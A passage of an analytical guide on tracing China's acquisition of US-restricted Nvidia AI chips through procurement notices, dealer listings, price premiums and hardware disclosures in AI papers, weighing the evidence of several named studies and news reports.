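Chinese procurement notices identify the universities, laboratories and military units that want restricted chips, whereas company registries and shipment records mostly lead investigators to intermediaries. A detailed notice gives the chip model, the price and the local seller. It seldom shows whether the chips arrived, and almost never shows how they entered China.

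### Why buyers publish, and where

China's Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, requires state bodies and public universities to advertise their larger purchases and publish the results. Buying a restricted Nvidia chip does not break Chinese law, so buyers have had little reason to hide the purchase.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also publishes many of its unclassified requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggest in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA does so partly to attract commercial firms from outside the traditional defence industry. CSET has studied these documents for years.

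Investigators search three kinds of website. The Ministry of Finance's China Government Procurement Network carries notices from central and many local bodies. The PLA has its own portal, where military units post requests and local contractors bid. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* reports that a Business Insider review of that portal found requests for Nvidia products for servers and a robotic dog. Universities post purchases on their own sites, including small purchases that may never appear on the ministry's site.

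Some of China's largest chip users don't appear on these sites. Private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba don't have to advertise what they buy, and the PLA doesn't publish its classified purchases. Notices also disappear, so investigators need to save a copy of each one they find.

### From intention to acceptance

A purchase can produce a notice at each of five stages.

| Stage | Usual Chinese heading | What it shows | What can still go wrong |
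|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 采购意向公开 | The buyer plans a purchase | The buyer drops or changes the plan |
| Tender or request for quotations | 公开招标, 询价 | The buyer is asking for these goods now | Nobody suitable bids |
| Award | 中标公示, 成交公告 | The buyer has chosen a seller, usually at a stated price | A rival objects, or the seller backs out |
| Contract | 合同公告 | Both sides have signed | The seller delivers late, or not at all |
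| Acceptance | 验收公告 | The buyer has confirmed that goods arrived | The goods are a substitute for the original model |

Acceptance notices would be the most useful, but buyers rarely publish them for goods, so most studies trace purchases only as far as the award. An award is still a fairly good sign that a sale went ahead, because a winning bidder that refuses to sign without good reason can lose its deposit and be banned from public contracts. The ban would matter little, however, to a shell company created for one order.

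Adding up the quantities in procurement notices can greatly overstate the number of chips. Suppose a university wants eight H100s and publishes a procurement intention, a tender, a notice that the tender failed, a second tender and an award. If all five notices list the eight chips, an analyst who adds them up will report 40. The correct entry is one award for eight chips, with delivery unconfirmed.

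### From a chip name to a seller

Chinese notices usually write chip names in Latin letters, so "H100" and "A800" work as search terms. Adding 英伟达 (Nvidia), 加速卡 (accelerator card), 服务器 (server) or 算力 (computing power) removes most unrelated results, such as pumps and printers. For broader searches, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used a long list of Chinese AI terms and then had a language model classify each notice. A person decided cases where the keywords and the model gave different results.

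Searching by name misses many requests because Chinese procurement rules discourage buyers from specifying a brand. Tenders often give minimum specifications instead, which an analyst can compare with Nvidia's products. These are typical figures for the versions that go into eight-chip servers:

| Chip | Memory, GB | Speed of links between chips, GB per second | Licence needed for China by |
|---|---|---|---|
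| A100 | 40 or 80 | 600 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 80 | 900 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 40 or 80 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 80 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 96 | 900 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 141 | 900 | Its first sale, in 2024 |

A tender that requires at least 80 GB of memory and 600 GB per second of interconnect bandwidth fits an A100 or an H100 but excludes an A800. A Chinese chip might also meet those requirements, so a match on specifications is weaker evidence than a tender that names a restricted chip.

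Some buyers specify only the server, which narrows down the possible chips but doesn't always identify the one they want. The NF5688M7, made by the Chinese company Inspur, can hold eight H100s or eight H800s, for example. A search limited to American server brands would miss relevant notices. WireScreen, a firm that sells data on Chinese companies, found in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from Inspur or Sugon, which the PLA accepts as domestic brands.

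A notice may list only "one batch of servers" and give the chip model in an attached PDF or spreadsheet. Chips also appear in unexpected contracts. The Wire China reported that in late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a 2.56 million yuan contract for building work that included four Nvidia workstations. Searching notice titles for "GPU" would have missed it, and even the full text might not show whether the workstations contained restricted chips.

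The next step is to compare the dates with the rule for that chip. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes an order for H800 cards that Tsinghua University awarded in July 2024, nine months after the H800 came under the controls. The contract required delivery within ten working days of signing, so the seller probably already had the cards or knew who did. However, the cards could have entered China lawfully before October 2023 or been smuggled in later.

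Notices from different stages of the same purchase share a project number. Searching for 20240597, the number of Tsinghua's H800 order, should bring up the original tender and any corrections. Linking the notices prevents double counting and helps when the award gives only a winner and a total price, because the chip model and quantity may appear only in the tender.

The investigator then looks up the buyer on the Entity List and the seller in China's company registry, using Chinese names or registration codes because translations vary. For example, Burgiss reports that Beijing Parallel Technology won a contract to rent H800s to Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and WireScreen reports that Paratera won a 20 million yuan PLA contract for GPU time. Beijing Parallel Technology and Paratera are English names for the same listed company, 并行科技.

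A seller's relationship with Nvidia is a poor guide to whether its chips are lawful. The Wire China reports that the Tianjin company Sitonholy was an Nvidia "elite partner" when it won a military order in 2022. The United States sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024, and Nvidia says it has not done business with the company for several years. Checking whether a seller is under US sanctions doesn't help much either, since McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the commercial firms and research institutions supplying the PLA with AI-related goods were not.

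### Purchases by universities and research institutes

In April 2024, Reuters published a review of hundreds of tender documents. According to investingLive, the review found that 10 Chinese entities had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. South China Morning Post's *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips* adds that the sellers were 11 little-known Chinese retailers, which fulfilled the orders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration.

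That August, a New York Times investigation supported by C4ADS identified 12 state-affiliated entities that had bought restricted chips since the October 2022 controls, some of them on the Entity List. C4ADS had reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. Most public procurement has nothing to do with AI, so the small number of buyers relative to documents doesn't mean that such purchases are rare among chip users.

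Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista studied tender documents from 2025 and early 2026 and found that four universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips. Two more had tried to, but it was unclear whether they succeeded. Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s, according to a July notice, and Beihang University reported in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four A100s. Both universities have military links and are on the Entity List.

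C4ADS later counted chips rather than buyers and found that universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted chips in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The chips cost 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), or roughly $30,000 each on average. They were often part of large orders that included many other products.

The four examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) show how much the evidence varies within such a count:

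| Buyer | Goods | Stage | Restricted AI chip named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four A100s | Award | Yes |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender | Yes |
| Peking University Health Science Centre | Nvidia network switch, Dell storage, Huawei server | Award | No |
| Minzu University of China | Facial recognition server | Award | No |

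Only the first is an award for a named AI chip. If the total of 56 included the 12 chips in the Shanghai tender, about a fifth of it would be requests.

WireScreen (2026) identified 54 procurements of advanced AI hardware by Tsinghua University over seven months, including awards for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards. It traced the sellers' owners and managers and found both established suppliers and recently founded firms with little history. WireScreen drew no conclusion about whether the sellers delivered the hardware or where they got it.

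Demand for the H200 became more visible after the US government agreed to allow some sales. In June 2026, Bloomberg found at least seven universities with military or defence ties seeking H200s. These were only requests, and the universities may have hoped to get the chips under a licence. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, had little chance of getting one because they were on the Entity List.

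In October, Northwestern Polytechnical got as far as naming a supplier for two H200 cards, at a total of 874,700 yuan, or roughly $62,000 per card. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, describes this as a purchase, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the 21 October result does not confirm delivery or the cards' origin.

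### Requests from the military

The PLA was openly buying American AI chips before the controls existed. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, and concluded that probably none had needed an export licence. All seven vendors it identified were Chinese intermediaries, so the PLA's use of such companies is not in itself a response to the controls.

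WireScreen's military study covers a longer period and far more relevant records. It draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records and the A800 in 70, together nearly half of the records that name a model. The H100 appears in 58 and the H800 in 17.

These are counts of records, and many of the records concern chips that were legal to export when the notice appeared. The A100 came out in 2020, more than two years before the controls. WireScreen places the A800's 70 records in the year or so when Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence, although buyers on the Entity List were still off limits.

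WireScreen's title describes the PLA as "acquiring" chips, which goes beyond what the records show. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), some records show that suppliers agreed to deliver, but none documents delivery. Some tenders also failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's cyber force, had to relist several requests in another form after the controls began, so a count of records would include the same requests more than once.

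The largest contract in the study was worth 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology awarded it for a cluster of 474 servers. At about $116,000 each, the servers cost less than half as much as the H100 servers that the Indian company Shreya sent to Russia, so they may not have contained eight top chips each.

Military notices are most informative when they state a chip's intended use. In January 2024, a cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a military laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling using Chinese language models. Another request, from July 2025, was for an H20 server to run simulations.

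McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including some for rented computing. In a July 2024 request, a PLA unit wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer with "NVIDIA V100 or A100" chips. The older V100 falls below BIS's performance limits, so the supplier could have met that requirement without a controlled chip.

Probasco and colleagues looked more broadly at what the PLA wants AI for, examining more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found plans for targeting, tracking US naval forces, producing deepfakes and helping commanders make decisions. They largely left requests for semiconductors to later research, so most of these uses can't be tied to a particular chip. Software may connect the PLA's use of AI to chips indirectly. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security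 Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, which McFaul and Bresnick say were trained on American-designed chips.

The studies are easier to compare with requests and purchases in separate columns.

| Study | Requests, or records of mixed stages | Awards or reported purchases |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2020 records | – | 24 contracts for 97 chips, before the controls |
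| Reuters, 2024 | – | 10 buyers |
| C4ADS and The New York Times, 2024 | – | 12 buyers |
| Baptista, March 2026 | 2 universities | 4 universities |
| McFaul and Bresnick, 2026 | Hundreds of military requests | – |
| WireScreen, military | More than 540 records naming a model | Included in the 540, with no separate total |
| WireScreen, Tsinghua | – | 54 procurements, not all of restricted chips |
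| Bloomberg, June 2026 | At least 7 universities seeking H200s | – |
| C4ADS, 2026 | At least one tender among its examples | At least 56 chips |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some purchases twice. Tsinghua's awards, for example, could appear in both of the last two purchase counts.

### Old stock and undelivered orders

Nvidia told Reuters in 2024 that the tenders specified products that had been widely available before the restrictions. This was a reasonable objection to that study, because the sellers fulfilled the orders between 3 and 103 days after the expanded controls took full effect on 17 November 2023. A retailer could easily have had servers left over from the summer, and Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used such stock.

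The objection weakens with time but never disappears for older chips. Beihang's notice came about 41 months after the October 2022 rule, but four A100s could still have come from a Chinese data centre that bought them lawfully in 2021 and later replaced them. An investigator would need serial numbers or a manufacturing date to rule that out.

Dealers could not have lawfully stockpiled H200s for China before the export limits took effect, because the chip's performance was already far above those limits when Nvidia began shipping it in 2024. Licensed sales became possible in 2026, but EconoTimes reports that the case-by-case route excludes transactions involving Northwestern Polytechnical. If the university's supplier delivers two genuine H200s, somebody has almost certainly broken US rules. Awards for H200s and Blackwell chips are therefore better leads for an investigator with limited time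 than the much more numerous notices for A100s.

It is harder to find out whether a seller delivered. The Wire China, for example, could not establish whether Sitonholy fulfilled its 2022 contract, worth 780,000 yuan. Later notices from the same buyer sometimes help. If the buyer seeks maintenance for an H100 server with a matching serial number, or memory to expand it, the server probably arrived. A second tender for the same equipment suggests the first purchase fell through, although the buyer may want more.

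Buyers' wording can also be misleading. Burgiss describes military notices from July 2024 and January 2025 as part of a pattern of procurement, but in both the buyers announced only an intent to buy H100s. The second notice, for a server with eight H100s, specified "genuine licensed products". The PLA probably meant that it didn't want counterfeits, since it had no realistic chance of getting a US export licence.

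### Nvidia's reply on quantity

Nvidia has also argued that the number of chips involved is trivial. In 2024 it called the chips in the Reuters study "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". In June 2026 it told The Wire China that the idea of the PLA relying on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" was silly, because China had more than enough domestic chips. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more.

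The PLA requested more than "a few dozen" chips. Three of the requests above already total 40 to 56 chips: 16 H100s, a server with eight H100s, and four A100 servers with four to eight chips each. But the notices don't show how many chips the PLA received, so they can't disprove Nvidia's figure for deliveries.

Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips is a fair comparison for training the largest models, but many military tasks need far fewer. Running a model with 70 billion parameters at 16-bit precision requires about

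70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

of memory for the model alone. Two H100s have 160 GB between them, so the laboratory that requested 16 could have run several copies of such a model. Password cracking also works on a small scale, because each chip can test its own set of guesses.

Nvidia's claim that the PLA doesn't depend on American chips is better supported. A Reuters review carried by the Taipei Times found that military buyers were also seeking Huawei's chips. McFaul and Bresnick say that many of the notices they studied require domestic technology, and that they can't assess from public records how widely the PLA uses American chips.

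John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's military report, asked Nvidia in response how many of its advanced chips it would accept the PLA having. The export rules partly answer his question, since a buyer on the Entity List needs a licence for even one controlled chip. Procurement notices are well suited to finding such buyers because they identify who wants the chips and sometimes the intended use. The Wire China's later study of Nvidia's partners in China also counted buyers whose names were concealed in official records, assuming that concealment usually indicates a sensitive state body. This assumption is sensible for choosing leads, but it does not identify the user.

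The small totals in the notices are weak evidence of how many restricted chips China has. Even if all 56 chips in the C4ADS study were H100s, their computing capacity would be about 0.02% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled capacity. Epoch AI's median estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. The C4ADS count and Epoch AI's estimates could both be right, because most of the smuggled capacity could belong to private companies that never publish a tender.

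## Reading online listings and dealers' offers

Private companies in China don't have to publish tenders, but some buy from dealers, who need to attract customers. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so some dealers openly advertise the model, price and delivery time. An advertisement is weak evidence on its own, so an investigator has to follow it up, ideally until the seller produces a labelled server or a signed contract.

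### Who advertises, and where

In June 2023, Reuters reporters visited Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district. Shops there did not advertise A100s, but two vendors offered small numbers when asked discreetly (The Japan Times, 2023). By the end of 2024, sellers were advertising much more openly. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, found H100s and H200s on three large Chinese sites: the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, and Baidu Tieba, a forum that people often use as an informal marketplace.

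Dealers have since moved onto social media too. Tech Channel News' *Despite US curbs, $1b in Nvidia AI chips smuggled into China* describes offers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, ranging from gaming cards to ready-to-use B200 servers. Dealers also trade in private WeChat groups, so a search of public sites misses those offers.

People who post offers often don't own the goods. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet, found middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers. It also found repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards and modify restricted GPUs by hand. A card from one of these shops may contain parts from several other cards.

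Some advertisements also hint at how the chips entered China. Grunewald and Fist point to listings for H100 servers built by Chinese companies such as Inspur. These listings suggest that smugglers also bring in cards or baseboards, which are then installed in servers inside China. An investigator who searched shipment records only for complete servers would miss these parts.

### From an advertisement to a contract

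Suppose a post on Tieba offers 150 eight-chip H200 servers for delivery within a week. An investigator might have found it by searching for "H200" together with 现货 (in stock), 整机 (complete machine) or 模组 (module, often meaning a baseboard). Another useful term is 期货, which dealers use for goods they still have to order. Automated searches also return spare parts and rental offers, so Grunewald and Fist checked by hand whether each listing claimed to sell a controlled chip.

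The investigator should save the post immediately, because sellers edit and delete them. A useful record includes a screenshot, an archived copy, the web address, the date and time, the account name, the price, the claimed stock and any contact details. Shops on Chinese platforms generally have to display their business licence, which includes a company name that the investigator can look up in the registry.

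The next step is to identify duplicate listings. The same phone number, WeChat account or photograph in two listings suggests a single seller, or two brokers with the same supplier. If two accounts offer the same unusual quantity, such as 137 servers, they are probably offering the same servers.

A reverse image search can show whether a photograph came from a product page or an older listing. If the picture seems original, the investigator can compare the model and part number on the label with the description, and look up the serial number on the server maker's warranty page, which may give a shipping date. A copied label would pass both checks. A new photograph of the label beside a handwritten note of the current date would at least show that the seller has access to the machine.

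The investigator can then ask the seller where the servers are, when a buyer could inspect them, and who would issue the invoice. Someone who has the machines can usually answer quickly, while a broker may have to ask a supplier. A draft contract should give the seller's registered name, bank account, delivery date and deposit, but it is still only an offer and takes little effort to write. A signed contract with another customer is evidence of a sale, and a delivery receipt with serial numbers is stronger evidence.

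Buying a server to test the seller is risky. US rules forbid buyers from dealing in goods they know were exported illegally, and a dishonest seller may keep the deposit.

### How 132 listings became 100,000 H100s

In December 2024, Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. They searched only for H100s and H200s, which Nvidia released after the controls began. This excluded A100s, A800s and H800s that dealers could have bought lawfully.

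Some sellers on Tieba stated how many they had. Converted to GPUs, the stock averaged about 1,200 per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs,

which matches the paper's figure of around 100,000 H100s.

The calculation assumes that sellers on JD.com and Taobao, and Tieba sellers who gave no figure, had as much stock as the Tieba sellers who gave one. It also assumes that every listing describes different chips. This second assumption may be wrong, because Grunewald and Fist report in their appendix that they found about 70 sellers, who therefore had almost two listings each on average. If each seller's listings all described the same stock, the total would fall by nearly half, and it would fall further if several brokers were advertising the same supplier's chips.

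| Assumption | Implied GPUs |
|---|---|
| Every listing has its own stock | 98,400 |
| Each of 70 sellers has one stock | About 52,000 |
| Three sellers share each stock | About 17,000 |
| Five sellers share each stock | About 10,000 |

A few duplicate listings can greatly inflate the total if they advertise the largest stocks. Suppose 12 of the 57 server listings came from brokers offering the same 4,000 GPUs. Those listings would account for 48,000 of the 68,400 GPUs in the server total. Removing the 11 duplicates would cut the number of listings by only 19%, but it would cut the GPU total by 64%, to 24,400.

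The value of the claimed stock is another reason to doubt the stated quantities. The H100 servers that the Indian company Shreya sent to Russia averaged $32,500 per chip. At that price, 98,400 chips would be worth about $3.2 billion, an average of about $46 million in unsold goods for each of the 70 sellers. A few big dealers might manage that, but it seems very unlikely for the typical seller on a web forum. Many of the quantities were probably what sellers thought they could obtain.

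Grunewald and Fist call the stock data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. The listings could understate the trade, since large buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers. Stock figures also don't measure sales, because a dealer who always has 50 chips in stock might sell 50 a year or 50 a week.

They estimated annual smuggling through small resellers by multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, instead of using the claimed stock. They allowed for about half or double the 70 sellers, because some might have no real goods or run several storefronts, while others might not advertise. They assumed each seller averaged between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. With 70 sellers, that gives about 14,000 to 840,000 chips a year. Counting listings more carefully would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty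 is in sales per seller. National estimates built on these counts, including part of Epoch AI's, have the same weakness.

A Chinese start-up founder separately told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. That number is similar to the listing total but doesn't confirm it, because the founder was guessing at all the H100s in the country, while the listings cover only those for sale.

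### What reporters saw and what dealers told them

Three newspapers looked behind the advertisements by contacting dealers or examining their paperwork.

| Investigation | What reporters saw | What dealers told them |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, July 2024 | Advertisements from more than 70 distributors | Delivery usually took weeks; many sellers had dozens of chips a month |
| The New York Times, August 2024 | Nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips; one trader's evidence of a $103 million order | Some companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time |
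| Financial Times, July 2025 | Sales contracts and company filings | The B200 was the most sought-after chip |

The Wall Street Journal's reporters were in contact with 25 of the distributors. Grunewald and Fist write that the reporters could "verify" those 25, but Epoch AI quotes the newspaper as saying it had "direct contact" with them, which is a weaker claim. Contact confirms that a dealer exists, but the dealer may not have any chips. Semafor relays the newspaper's most detailed account of smuggling, from a Chinese student who was paid $600 to carry six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs. The account describes a route and a method but provides little evidence of how typical either was.

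The New York Times interviewed 11 dealers. The $103 million order is its strongest case, because the trader showed evidence of it instead of just describing it. Since that evidence came from the trader, an independent check would need evidence from another party to the deal, such as the supplier's serial numbers or the customer's acceptance record.

The Financial Times found that dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in three months, after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of those sales. Sales contracts are much better evidence than claimed stock because they show a specific buyer and seller agreeing on a price, but they may not show when the chips entered China. The headline of Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) places the smuggling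 after the new restriction, but some of the chips could have arrived earlier and been sold later.

Adding up contracts can also count the same machine more than once. If an importer sells a server to a wholesaler for $450,000 and the wholesaler sells it to a start-up for $500,000, the contracts total $950,000 for one machine. Converting money into chips adds uncertainty because the result depends on the assumed price. Epoch AI converted the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each. At $60,000 each, the same money would have bought fewer than 17,000.

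Some of the largest deals may never have been advertised. Grunewald and Fist describe a case reported by The Information, a technology news site, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company, with its own website, and rented data-centre space to fool Nvidia's inspectors. The order was larger than the stock of an average server listing in the scan, but a search of Chinese shopping sites would probably not have found it.

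### Prices and delivery times

The price premium is the extra amount that a buyer in China pays for the same product:

premium = price in China / price in the United States − 1.

A high premium suggests that the product is harder to get in China. The prices compared should be of the same type and for the same model and quantity. Quotes are better than listed prices, because sellers often list a placeholder and negotiate the real price in private.

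| Reported | Product | Price in China | US price used | Premium | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% | Two vendors |
| April 2026 | B300 server | $1.0 million | $550,000 | 82% | Four industry sources |
| June 2026 | DGX B300 server | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 175% | Several traders |
| November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated | 400–500% | Offers in Shenzhen |

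The 2023 figure is for small quantities. In *Tech war*, Pan and Deng reported an offer of $17,709 for an A100 at around the same time, a premium of about 77%. Prices then seem to have moved closer to US prices. The median price in the 2024 reports that Grunewald and Fist collected was 1.3 times the manufacturer's suggested price. Yet the reported deals had grown from tens of chips to hundreds or thousands, so smugglers had apparently become better at meeting demand.

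Rental prices that year also gave little sign of a shortage. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that renting Nvidia's high-end chips cost less in Chinese data centres than in American ones. Low rents could also mean that too many data centres were competing for customers, so low rents are weaker evidence of widespread smuggling than low purchase prices are.

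The market tightened in 2026. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, attributed the April price to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. In late 2025 the same server had cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000), barely above the US list price (The Next Web, 2026).

OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which relays a Financial Times report from June, uses a US price of $400,000. This makes the premium appear to jump from 82% to 175% in two months. With a US price of $550,000 in both months, it rises only from 82% to 100%. Most of the jump therefore comes from the difference in US prices, which may arise because the two reports describe different configurations.

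The November figure, from *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), is the highest price found. The April and June figures are what several traders considered normal, so the real increase may be smaller than it appears in the table. BIS's new rule on remote access can't explain most of the increase, because *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had already reported a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November, about a week before BIS announced the rule. Downing's headline calls the product a "rack", which can mean anything from one server to a cabinet with 72 chips, so it would be worth checking the configuration before adding this price to a series.

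The premium can rise even while more chips are being smuggled, if demand grows faster than supply. A fall in lawful supply can also raise it. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Chinese customs had frozen imports of chips that the United States had approved, leaving more buyers competing for smuggled ones. Servers with A100s, then five years old, had tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as 600,000 yuan. Many of these servers may have been in China lawfully for years, so their price reflects a general shortage of computing power.

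Delivery times help analysts interpret prices. A dealer who can deliver tomorrow probably has the server nearby, while one who needs four weeks may have to order it from abroad. In 2024, smuggled chips usually arrived within weeks, which fits that year's fairly low premiums. If prices and delivery times both rise while fewer dealers have stock, supply has probably fallen behind demand. If prices rise but dealers can still deliver the next day, they may be charging more for the risk.

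Sellers may also quote short delivery times to win a sale. In mid-2025, some were taking orders for the B300 and promising quick delivery before Nvidia had launched it, so they did not yet have the product, though they may well have had good suppliers.

### Fakes, bait, boasts and lawful stock

Grunewald and Fist think at least some of the listings they found were probably fake or offered counterfeit goods. A seller could put an H100 label on an H800 card, which looks much the same and may be lawful old stock. Software that reads the chip's identity would usually expose the swap, but a photograph wouldn't. A photograph also wouldn't show that a server case with a genuine label was empty.

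Bait listings advertise a real product at an unrealistic price. If a dealer lists an H200 server for 200,000 yuan, then tells every caller that it has just sold out but an older model is available, the listing is at most evidence about the older model. Leaving it in a price series would make H200s look cheap and plentiful.

Boasts are harder to catch because they are often partly true. One smuggler told The Information that he obtained thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales staff. The claim is plausible, since smugglers do handle Dell and Supermicro servers, but it is also what a dealer would say to impress a customer. Serial numbers from several deliveries would be a good test, because the manufacturers could look up who first bought the machines.

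Lawful stock can also produce a sudden wave of offers. According to a CNBC report relayed in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), sellers offered thousands of B300s after BIS restricted remote access in November 2026. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the surge came directly from the rule. An owner in Malaysia who sells unneeded servers to an American company hasn't diverted anything, but an automated search could easily count the offer as black-market supply.

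In the same month, the reporter Joshua Yang found B300 servers for sale in Shenzhen, where one vendor said that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. Yang could see that the servers were on offer, but he had only the vendor's word for the other customers' nationalities. The surplus outside China and the prices inside it give dealers a strong reason to buy servers abroad and sell them in China. A server bought for $600,000 in Southeast Asia and sold for $3.4 million in Shenzhen would bring in $2.8 million before smuggling costs. Investigators could record the serial numbers of servers on sale in Southeast Asia now, then look for the same numbers in Chinese listings over the following months.

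## Reading research papers and model reports for hardware use

Many Chinese AI companies publish technical reports about their models, and some name the chips used. University researchers do the same for much smaller experiments. These documents are better evidence of use than a tender or an advertisement, but they often omit the chip's location and almost never explain how its owner got it.

### Where authors name their chips, and why

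Papers usually describe their hardware in the experiment section. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, reports further training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model on eight machines with 128 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Other papers put the details in an appendix. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) includes an appendix table listing eight Nvidia H200s and the other parts of the server.

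A paper's acknowledgements may list a supercomputing centre or company that provided computing time. Model cards, the description pages that accompany downloadable models, often have a space for the type of hardware and the cloud provider, though many developers leave it blank. Settings files and logs in code repositories can include a chip's name even when the paper doesn't.

Authors name their hardware mainly because their results are hard to interpret without it. A claim that a program runs twice as fast means little if readers don't know which chip it ran on, and anyone repeating an experiment needs to know what hardware it requires. Computing centres often ask users to credit them. Companies can also have a commercial reason, such as showing that they trained a good model cheaply.

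### From a chip name to an explanation

An investigator first collects papers by institution, perhaps starting with universities on the Entity List, and searches the full text, appendices and linked code for chip names. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an audit for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists further search terms, including CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform), nvidia-smi (a command that lists the Nvidia chips in a machine) and 昇腾 (Ascend).

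An investigator then has to read each search result, because a paper may mention an H100 only to compare published speeds, and CUDA code shows only that a program can run on Nvidia chips. The investigator also needs to check who used the chip and for what. A search for "DeepSeek-V4" and "Ascend" would find *SLAI T-Rex*, which describes what other researchers did with the finished model and isn't evidence that DeepSeek made the model on Huawei chips.

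The next step is to date the experiment, which may have taken place months before publication. Software versions help. The H200 paper names the exact build of the program it tested, so the test can't be older than that build.

Locating the machine is usually harder. A named cloud service or computing centre may reveal its location. A co-author in Singapore is only a hint, since that person may have contributed ideas instead of a server. The investigator can then sort each case into one of four groups.

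| Group | Typical case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before the controls | A university names A100s in 2024 | Its papers from 2021 describe the same machine |
| Lawful variant | A company names H800s | A purchase date before the rule changed |
| Rented abroad | A company names H100s and a foreign cloud | The cloud's region, a contract or a bill |
| Unexplained | A university names H200s in its own laboratory in 2025 | Nothing in the paper fits the other three groups |

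The fourth group is a list of leads. The eight H200s in the 2025 paper would belong in this group if they had been in China, because Nvidia had always needed a licence to sell that chip there, but the table gives no location. The table also lists DDR4 memory, which the Intel processor it names does not support, so at least one line was probably copied from an older table, and a chip name could be wrong for the same reason.

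### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

Reports on large training runs often also include enough numbers to check whether the stated chips could have done the work. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the variant that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, and that pre-training, the main stage of training, took 2.664 million chip-hours.

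The amount of work depends on the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and on the tokens (pieces of text) it processes. A common rule allows six operations per parameter per token. Two are for the multiplication and addition that produce the model's prediction, and roughly four are for working out how to correct the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

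6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The chip-hours convert to

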